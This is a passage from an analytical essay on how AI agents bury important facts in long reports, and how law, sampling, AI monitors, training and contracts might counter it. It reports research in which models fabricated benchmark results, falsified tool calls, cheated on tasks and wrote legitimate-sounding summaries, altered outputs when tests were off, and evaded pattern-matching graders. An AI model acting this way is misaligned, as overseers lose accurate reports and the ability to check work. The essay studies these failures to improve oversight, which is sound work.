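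When reading time is limited, someone has to decide how much of it each agent's report gets. If a reader has an hour for reports from 30 agents, equal shares would give each report two minutes, even if one agent has lost customer records and the other 29 have nothing unusual to report. A single combined report would be better, with one line for each routine job, so that most of the hour goes to the lost records. The software that combines the reports could bury the important one, but a company can test one combined report more thoroughly than 30 separate ones.

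A company could charge for words instead of limiting them. If the overseer's time costs $60 an hour and she reads 15,000 words in that hour, each word costs 0.4 cents to read. If a vendor whose agent writes at $50 per million words also had to pay that reading cost, its cost per word would be 81 times as high, and the most profitable length in the earlier example would fall from a million words to about 111,000. That is still 44 times what she can read in ten minutes. A charge works well against idle padding, which gains the producer little, but a producer with $20,000 to gain from an unread fact will pay it, so a firm limit is better for those cases.

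Developers can apply a similar penalty in training by reducing a model's reward for each word it writes. The objection about omission applies here too. If the model loses reward for length but not for leaving out important information, it would learn to omit the fact that it skipped the test suite before it learned to cut a cheerful opening.

### Short reports and full logs

The company can limit the length of the report, but it should keep the action log complete. If the surrounding software kept only the log's first 2,500 words, it would discard evidence that an auditor needs to check the report.

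This division works because the overseer has to read the report but only looks things up in the log. If the report points to entry 5,870, she doesn't have to read the other 5,999 entries. But an agent under a length limit may put awkward facts only in the log, and *Vento* weighs against accepting that as disclosure.

A full log can also be inaccurate. METR estimates that over 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. If an overseer relies on a log she hasn't read, the company needs an independent check on it, such as the database's own count of customer records.

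### Sampling

An overseer can also read a random part of the material closely. In the migration, she could pick 200 of the original 40,000 records and look for each one in the new database. With 312 records missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (39,688/40,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 79%

She has to draw the sample from the old database. The agent in the coverage statement compared 200 *transferred* records with the originals, and checking only transferred records can't find one that never arrived.

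Sampling works here because the loss is spread over hundreds of records, but it is poor at finding a single event. If she reads 200 of the 6,000 log entries at random, she has a 3.3 percent chance of reading entry 5,870. Even if 100 randomly chosen entries contain no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 180 faulty entries in this log.

Sampling suited the METR investigators' question of whether they had been given nearly all the relevant transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Three people could do that in a few days, but they could not have checked 70,000 messages one at a time.

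Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether staff understand a sample of their work, rather than checking a sample of the text. In a "comprehension audit", an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and asks the staff responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, they must stop developing it until they can. Bodkin and colleagues hope that staff will read more carefully because any of their work might be chosen. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated systems more, but they have not yet shown that their own audits have this effect.

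A small version would take the overseer of the migration a few minutes. Her manager could ask her, for one job in 20, which records did not transfer and which tests did not run. If she can't answer, either she skimmed the report or the agent buried the facts, and it is worth finding out which. To deter a vendor, spot checks also have to carry a large penalty. If checks cover one report in 20, a vendor that gains $20,000 from each buried fact would have to expect to lose more than $400,000 whenever a check exposed one.

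### The case for AI readers

Burying information may seem impossible if an AI system reads every word. METR's investigators eventually had permission to process 400 million tokens a minute, more than a million times a person's reading speed. At that rate, an AI system could read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in less than four minutes. AI has reduced the effort of reading as well as writing, so in the model *r* rises as *c* falls.

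People are also not very reliable at this work. In a study that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions judged the relevance of the same 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. The share of groups that each team marked relevant ranged from 23 to 54 percent. RAND attributes the disagreement mainly to human error in applying the criteria rather than to unclear documents.

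Even then, lawyers had a promising alternative called predictive coding, in which they classify a sample of documents, software uses their decisions to score the rest, and they correct the software until the results stabilize. The few early studies suggested the software found at least as many relevant documents as people did, and one estimated that it would have cut the lawyers' review hours by about 80 percent. Much better systems are available now, and METR says its investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI assistance.

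For a single migration, the case for an AI reader is strong. A log of 6,000 entries costs little to process, the overseer would otherwise read almost none of it, and a model that misses some problems is better than no reader. But reading is expensive when there are thousands of agents, as shown by the $400,000 that METR used and the $500,000 a day that OpenAI is spending.

### Why a searchable fact can still be buried

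A search finds only what somebody thinks to ask for. An AI reader can look for problems without a specific question, but it then has to recognize which facts matter. In every AgentMonBench failure that researchers examined, the model had been given the relevant log entries.

In one example from METR's investigation, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an inaccurate and innocuous description. The analysis agent read the transcript and included the episode in its write-up, but did not clearly state that this was a malicious and deceptive act. Readers of such a summary would be in much the same position as shareholders who receive all the facts in a form that obscures what they mean.

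METR's analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calling the AI analysis "very credulous". In an earlier experiment, a model that judged agents' claims also erred on the lenient side. The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes too. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Different instructions reduced some of the problems, and newer models may do better.

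Placement can affect a model as well as a person. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) asked the model Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions and inserted the same short paragraph of wrong advice at different places in the prompt. Without the advice, the model got about 1 percent of the questions wrong. When the advice only named a wrong option, the error rate was 10.9 percent with the advice at the start and 21.7 percent with it at the end. When the advice also argued for the wrong option, placing it at the end led to fewer errors, 40.4 percent compared with 67.2 percent just before the question.

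The experiment tested one model on short prompts, and it measured whether bad advice misled the model, not whether the model overlooked a fact in a long document. Models also vary a great deal. Ni cites another study in which a note from a supposedly verified source overturned 45 percent of this model's correct answers but under 1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a model gives every passage equal weight, or that important facts are safe in one particular place. Before relying on a monitoring model, a company should give it the same log several times with the material fact in different places and check that its verdict stays the same.

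So an agent may still have buried a fact that a model could have found. If the company runs a tested model on every report and log, and the overseer sees a short list of what it found, a fact on that list has reached her. But if she merely could have used such a model, she is no better off than the shareholders in *Vento*, who could also have searched.

### What producers do when machines read

Producers may also respond to AI readers by disclosing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a theoretical model of this in companies whose investors use AI to process what the companies publish. In the model, AI readers process disclosures better but sometimes hallucinate information unrelated to the company's real condition. Hallucinations make it harder for investors to tell when a company has withheld something. They also lead investors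 to give less weight to what the company does disclose, which lowers the reward for disclosing.

He tested the theory using the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies whose disclosures received more AI processing reduced their voluntary disclosures afterwards. Investors processed information faster, but Bertomeu found no evidence of a net increase in its quality. The study concerns voluntary disclosures, so it doesn't suggest that companies dropped anything the law required. It does suggest that better readers can lead companies to omit information they would otherwise have buried, much as a length limit can.

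Agents are easier to check than these companies in one respect, because a monitoring model can read an action log that the agent did not write, whereas an investor's AI can read only what the company decides to publish.

That protection doesn't extend to the parts of the record that the agent composes, such as its written reasoning. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites experiments in which penalizing models for their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer who penalizes an agent during training for everything an AI reader flags in its reasoning may therefore get reasoning that looks cleaner but is less informative. It is safer to use the reader's findings to decide whether to accept the work, and to keep them out of the agent's training.

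## Who owes the duty, and whether intent matters

When a company buries a fact, a court can fine it or order it to publish a correction. A court can't do either to the migration agent, which owns nothing and isn't a legal person, so a rule about the agent's report has to bind the people who build, sell or use the agent. The rule's drafters also have to decide whether those people should be held responsible for every buried fact, or only for facts that somebody meant to hide.

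### Finding a person to bind

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often consult, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. An AI system is not a person, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. So if a customer suffers because her record is among the 312, she would complain to the company, even though the AI agent's report misled the company itself.

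The company would then try to hold its suppliers responsible. A developer trained the model, and a vendor may have built the agent on top of it. The developer has more influence over the model's behavior but may never see a migration report. The vendor writes the agent's standing instructions, designs the report template and builds the log, and could change all of these within days. That makes the vendor the best candidate to be held responsible for a particular report, with a right to recover from the developer if the model caused the problem.

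Securities law also spreads responsibility among several people. According to Langevoort, a company's senior executives must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, its filings are accurate. To be confident of this, they must set up controls over the information that reaches them. Lawyers and auditors who notice a serious problem must report it to people higher up. A vendor could similarly name an officer to certify every quarter that its agents' reports match their logs. The officer couldn't read every report, so she would need a testing program before she could honestly sign.

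### How much fault the law requires

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, according to appeals courts, recklessness. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a small brokerage had taken his customers' money and forbidden anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the auditors because the customers had accused them only of negligence.

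A company has no mind of its own, so judges usually ask what its officers knew. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors wouldn't need to identify the executive who lied, because somebody who knew the truth must have approved the announcement. A checker could reason similarly about an agent that reports moving all 40,000 records right after its script lists 312 rejections.

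Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company that issues securities is liable to buyers if its registration statement contains a material misstatement or leaves out a required fact, even if the mistake was innocent. Its few defences include showing that the buyer already knew the truth or that something else caused the loss. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

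Judges in discovery disputes match the penalty to the fault. A lawyer who signs a discovery response without a reasonable inquiry faces sanctions unless she had substantial justification, whether or not she meant to hide anything. If a party carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept, Rule 37(e) lets the judge order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records before telling the jury to assume they were unfavourable or ending the case.

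### False reports without a visible plan

Developers can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning can be a poor guide to the model's intent. Researchers found this in 2026 when they investigated task gaming, in which a model takes actions that look like completing a task but don't complete it. Being able to read the reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make an AI agent's intent easier to establish than an executive's.

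In one of their environments, an agent had to make a chart program draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It was to mark the work ready if it succeeded and undo its changes if it failed. In one run, the machine was overloaded, and the benchmark gave DeepSeek v4 Pro times from 164 to 811 milliseconds. The model timed part of the program at 129 milliseconds, guessed 20 for the rest and concluded that it had met the target. It marked the work ready and wrote that the full benchmark had shown a time under 150 milliseconds.

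The researchers replayed that final step 100 times, and the model made up a benchmark result 38 times. When an automated reviewer then asked whether anyone had verified the speed, the model invented benchmark figures in 109 of 691 replies. The published example of the model's reasoning before such a reply mentions the reviewer's question and contains no plan to deceive.

In another run, the model behaved in a more calculating way. It met the time limit by changing the charts, after noting that the automated tests that would have caught this were switched off. When the researchers replayed the decision with a notice that the tests were back on, it stopped submitting the altered charts. The same notice didn't help in the run with the unreliable benchmark, where the model marked the work ready in 73 of 96 replays without the notice and 55 of 57 with it, often reasoning that it could try again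 if the tests failed. An overseer would have received a false claim of success in both runs, though only the one with the altered charts seems to have depended on escaping detection.

Even an explicit statement of motive may explain little. In a puzzle that the model could pass only by cheating, it sometimes wrote that it would submit an honest answer, then wrote that it wanted to pass, and cheated. When the researchers replayed these moments with a different sentence in place of the one about wanting to pass, cheating fell by about 5 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from no effect.

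Another model left much clearer evidence. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B to find a secret number using a limited set of clues, and forbade it to get the number any other way. In its reasoning during one run, the model described reading the answer file as cheating and predicted that nobody would detect it. When the task also required the model to summarize its method, 46 of the 50 summaries from runs in which it cheated described a legitimate search.

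These results come from artificial tasks, and the replays often start from a single run. The results don't show how much misreporting in ordinary work is planned. The researchers suspect that models learned to write misleading reports because the scoring systems used in training rated such reports higher, but they did not test this.

People also bury facts without planning to. Langevoort describes how companies' discussions about disclosure can turn into skilled rationalization, in which managers cannot separate the company's interest from their own. An executive who has persuaded herself that a lost customer will return may leave no record of intent to mislead.

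### Judging the output alone

Under an output test, a report fails if it omits or misplaces a material fact that was available to the agent, regardless of the reasons behind the report. OverclaimBench takes this approach by defining a misleading report without reference to intent.

The main argument for an output test is that the agent's intent doesn't change the harm to the overseer. She accepts a migration with 312 customers missing whether the agent hid the loss deliberately or merely produced the cheerful summary that its training had rewarded. The FTC likewise doesn't have to prove intent to show that an advertisement is deceptive.

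Requiring proof of intent would also weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent buried failures. Suppose each buried failure costs the company $10,000, but the company can prove intent in only one case out of ten. The vendor then expects to pay $1,000 per buried failure and has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent one. If it had to pay for every buried failure, it would have reason to spend up to $10,000.

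An output test does discard useful information. A model that hides failures only when nobody is checking may pass every test and then bury facts once it is in use, so a company needs to know about that tendency before buying the agent. Evaluators can look for it by running the same task with and without oversight, which no court can do with an executive. They would have to make the absence of oversight convincing, because a more capable model might recognize the test.

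Liability without fault can also encourage defensive writing. A vendor that is liable for every omission but not for clutter will have its agent mention everything, producing the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*. The output test therefore has to penalize excessive length and misplaced facts as well as omissions.

Section 11 goes too far when it makes a company liable for a fact that nobody there could have known. Suppose the old database had silently deleted 50 customers before the agent connected to it. The migration report would be incomplete, but the agent would not have buried anything. Under a fair output test, a checker uses the log to determine whether the agent received the fact, without having to judge the agent's state of mind.

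The approach to records lost in discovery is the best fit for AI agents. The vendor should correct any report that buries a recorded fact and pay for the resulting harm, regardless of intent. Evidence that the agent hides facts when it expects to escape detection should bring a more severe response, such as withdrawing it from use.

### The duty to inform a principal

The securities and discovery rules govern dealings between parties whose interests can conflict. A litigant is suspicious of what her opponent sends, but an overseer expects her agent to be on her side.

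Human agents owe a broader duty for that reason. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal (the person the agent works for) facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent has reason to know that the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's work. The duty does not apply if telling the principal would breach a superior duty to somebody else.

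This differs from the half-truth rule because the principal doesn't need to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. If the migration agent were a human contractor working as the company's agent, he would have to mention the skipped test suite even if he had written nothing about testing. The words "should know" can also require him to find things out. If he never looked at the error file, he couldn't defend himself by saying he didn't know about the 312 rejections.

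Timing also matters more. A prospectus has to be complete when investors buy, but a contractor should usually report a problem, such as the missing password, as soon as he discovers it.

Some agents must also help the principal understand what they disclose. The California Department of Real Estate says a real-estate agent must fully disclose material facts, and must also "explain" and "counsel" so that the client can make an informed decision. Labeling a fact or placing it prominently would not satisfy that duty if the client still didn't know what the fact meant for her. A model advising a tenant might have to explain that, under her lease, missing a notice date would cost her another year's rent.

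Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to an agent's disloyal conduct, such as taking a commission from the other side, but her consent counts only if the agent disclosed every material fact that he knew or should have known. The rule concerns disloyalty rather than careless work, so it applies to the migration only by analogy. By that analogy, accepting the migration shouldn't stop the company from complaining later about records that the report buried.

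The duty to inform is more flexible than the anti-burial rules in other ways. It requires reasonable effort rather than success, and a principal can say that she doesn't want certain facts. An overseer could tell the agent to leave out failed duplicates, whereas a company can't agree to omissions on behalf of thousands of shareholders. Section 8.11 also doesn't regulate the order or format of a report, although an agent who put a serious loss on page 40 would struggle to show that he had made a reasonable effort to disclose it.

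A vendor might object that it sold software and never agreed to act as anyone's representative, which is often a strong argument under current law. The AI agent may follow the vendor's standing instructions as well as the company's, and the vendor might prefer that its customers not dwell on failures. A human agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them must tell each about the other and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect either one's judgment. If a vendor has told its AI agent to keep bad news out of opening paragraphs, the company should at least be able to find that out.

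### A proposed duty of truthfulness

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a broader obligation for companies that provide language models in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They are concerned about "careless speech", which is plausible, confident output that contains subtle errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. They argue that the damage accumulates slowly, as people come to share a narrower and less accurate picture of the world.

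"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only scattered truth-telling duties in European law, mostly for particular professions, sectors and public bodies. It therefore proposes a legal duty for providers to minimize careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with established facts and draw on varied and representative sources. They would also have to report publicly on how they did this and involve the public in decisions about contested subjects.

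The duty Wachter and colleagues propose would overlap with the anti-burial rules for some answers. A model that tells a tenant she can leave after a year, without mentioning the notice period, has oversimplified in the way that concerns them. But they designed the duty for errors and narrow sources, so it is less useful for a report in which every sentence is true. The migration agent needs only one source, its own log, and adding others wouldn't move the 312 records off the last page.

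The proposed duty would also be hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues themselves argue that a person could seldom prove fault, causation and damage when the harm is gradual and spread across society. A regulator would have to act instead, and it would need a way to measure whether a model's sources were representative. Giving space to sources that are wrong would make the answer less accurate. As a safeguard, the proposal lets no single body decide what is true, but this may make it hard for a provider to know in advance whether it has complied.

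Free speech law also makes a general duty of truthfulness difficult to impose. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that European human rights law protects even incorrect statements until they infringe someone else's rights, and American constitutional law would probably be a greater obstacle. Requiring a paid agent to report the failures in its own log restricts much less speech.

Their most useful precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed the name of a company chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though neither association had any basis. The chairman lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice decided in his favour in 2013. It held Google responsible because Google's own software had produced the suggestions. Google did not have to screen every suggestion in advance, but once somebody notified it of a violation, it had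 to prevent similar ones.

The case concerned damage to a person's reputation, so it may not extend to ordinary inaccuracy. But a duty that begins when the vendor is told of a flaw would suit vendors of AI agents. It requires no proof of intent, and it doesn't hold a vendor responsible for a flaw that nobody could have predicted. Once one customer showed that the agent reports skipped tests as successes, the vendor would have to fix the problem for all its customers. The weakness is that the first customer has to discover the buried information.

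### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act already has some rules on what the people around an AI system must be able to see. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work.

| Articles | Who must comply | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
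| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers can interpret the output and receive clear instructions for use | Same dates |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | People can oversee the system effectively | Same dates |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems, high-risk or not | People learn that they are dealing with AI or seeing certain AI-generated material | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates on which the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, including AI in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The Act's general starting date did not move, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Providers whose generators of synthetic content were on the market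 before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

An agent that moves customer records between databases wouldn't normally be high-risk, so Articles 12 to 14 wouldn't cover the migration even in 2028. Those articles would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants and reports to a recruiter.

Article 14 is the most relevant provision for that recruiter. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable overseers to monitor the system, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider whose agent puts its failures at the end of a long report has arguably not met this duty, but the Article has no rule on the order or prominence of information. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of that bias. Context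 would include how long a deployer gives its recruiter to read each report, such as two minutes.

Article 13 requires the instructions that come with a system to be concise, complete, correct and clear. It does not apply that standard to each report the system writes.

Article 50 comes closest to regulating placement. Much like the FTC's guidance, it governs both form and timing: people must receive its notices in a clear and distinguishable way, no later than when they first encounter the system or its material. But the notices cover only the fact that AI is involved, which the migration's overseer already knows. Wachter and colleagues similarly object that labelling a text as machine-written doesn't show whether it is true.

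### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic address misleading emphasis more directly in the specifications they publish for their models. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant not to deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and to be forthright about its actions, especially any that a reasonable user might find surprising or objectionable. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic rules out trying to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do.

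These documents cover much of what the half-truth rule and the duty to inform require. Under both documents, it would be wrong for an agent to deliberately play down the 312 missing records. But neither contains a rule, checkable by a program, about where information must appear, such as a requirement to state failures beside a claim of success.

Their main prohibitions also depend on intent, since they concern impressions that a model deliberately creates or tries to create. DeepSeek's invented benchmark might not breach a prohibition worded that way if the model did not intend to mislead. The passages about being forthright and honest about one's work don't depend on intent, so they are a better basis for an output test. A developer could add the prominence requirement to them.

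### Replacing a court's sanctions

A company avoids burying facts partly because it fears being sued. An AI agent or its supplier needs a comparable reason not to bury them.

Training comes closest to punishing the model itself. Over many thousands of attempts, a developer can reward reports that disclose failures in the right place and penalize those that don't. OpenAI's work on confessions rewards honesty separately from task performance. With either method, the grader has to see both the log and the report.

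The study of task gaming also suggests penalizing honest failure less. When DeepSeek could earn partial credit for passing most of a set of tests, it cheated much less than when it had to pass them all. In one version of the task, letting it ask the user a question cut cheating from 12.2 percent to 0.4 percent. A developer could therefore give an agent credit for transferring 39,688 records and accurately accounting for the rest, and let it ask for a missing password.

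Release criteria put pressure on the developer. It could commit to withholding a model that buries failures in more than 1 percent of test migrations. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, it would need 299 runs with no buried failures, because a model that buries failures 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing that many without burying one. Somebody outside the company should choose the tasks, since a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to pick easy ones.

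A contract for a particular job could let the company hold back part of the fee until it has compared the report with the log, and require the vendor to redo the work at its own expense if the report buried a failure. It could also set a fixed sum for the vendor to pay for each buried fact, so that the two sides don't have to argue about damages. A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, which are unlikely to include any of this.

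Provider liability would protect customers who can't negotiate, but existing law leaves large gaps. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of negligence. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and the loss of data that they don't use professionally, so the company couldn't use it to recover the cost of its 312 lost business records. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but has withdrawn it. For now, the company would depend mostly on its contract and national law.

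### Compliance in form only

Any of these penalties can teach an agent, or its vendor, to satisfy the measurement without informing the reader. The task-gaming researchers saw this when they told models how a grader would check their work. DeepSeek had to write a script that checked every Python file in a project before accepting a change. When the prompt said that a simple pattern-matching program would inspect the script, the model often guessed that the program would only search for a particular command, so it included the command but made it run only in some cases.

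Asking for more documentation can have the same result. The researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that a grader would review its record of guesses for signs of a systematic search. It cheated about as often, in 45 of 94 runs compared with 41 of 98 before, and falsified the record in 26 of those 45. When they said that a grader would review every command it had run, cheating fell significantly. The model could edit the record of guesses, but its commands left traces elsewhere. A coverage statement or an open-items section needs to be checked against such traces.

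The opening of a migration report could also become a formality. An agent that must mention failures in its first paragraph might always use the same stock wording, such as "312 validation exceptions occurred", which an overseer learns to skip. A program checking the report would find the number and approve it. Regulators deal with such evasions by keeping a general standard to back up their specific rules. The SEC's staff, for example, say that prominence depends on facts and circumstances.

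Evaluators can do the same by checking most reports with a program and a random few with timed readers, who are harder to game than a program that searches for words. They should also keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. If reports keep passing the program while fewer readers can say what went wrong, the evaluators need to rewrite the rule the program checks, and the vendor shouldn't be able to defend a misleading report by pointing to its score.
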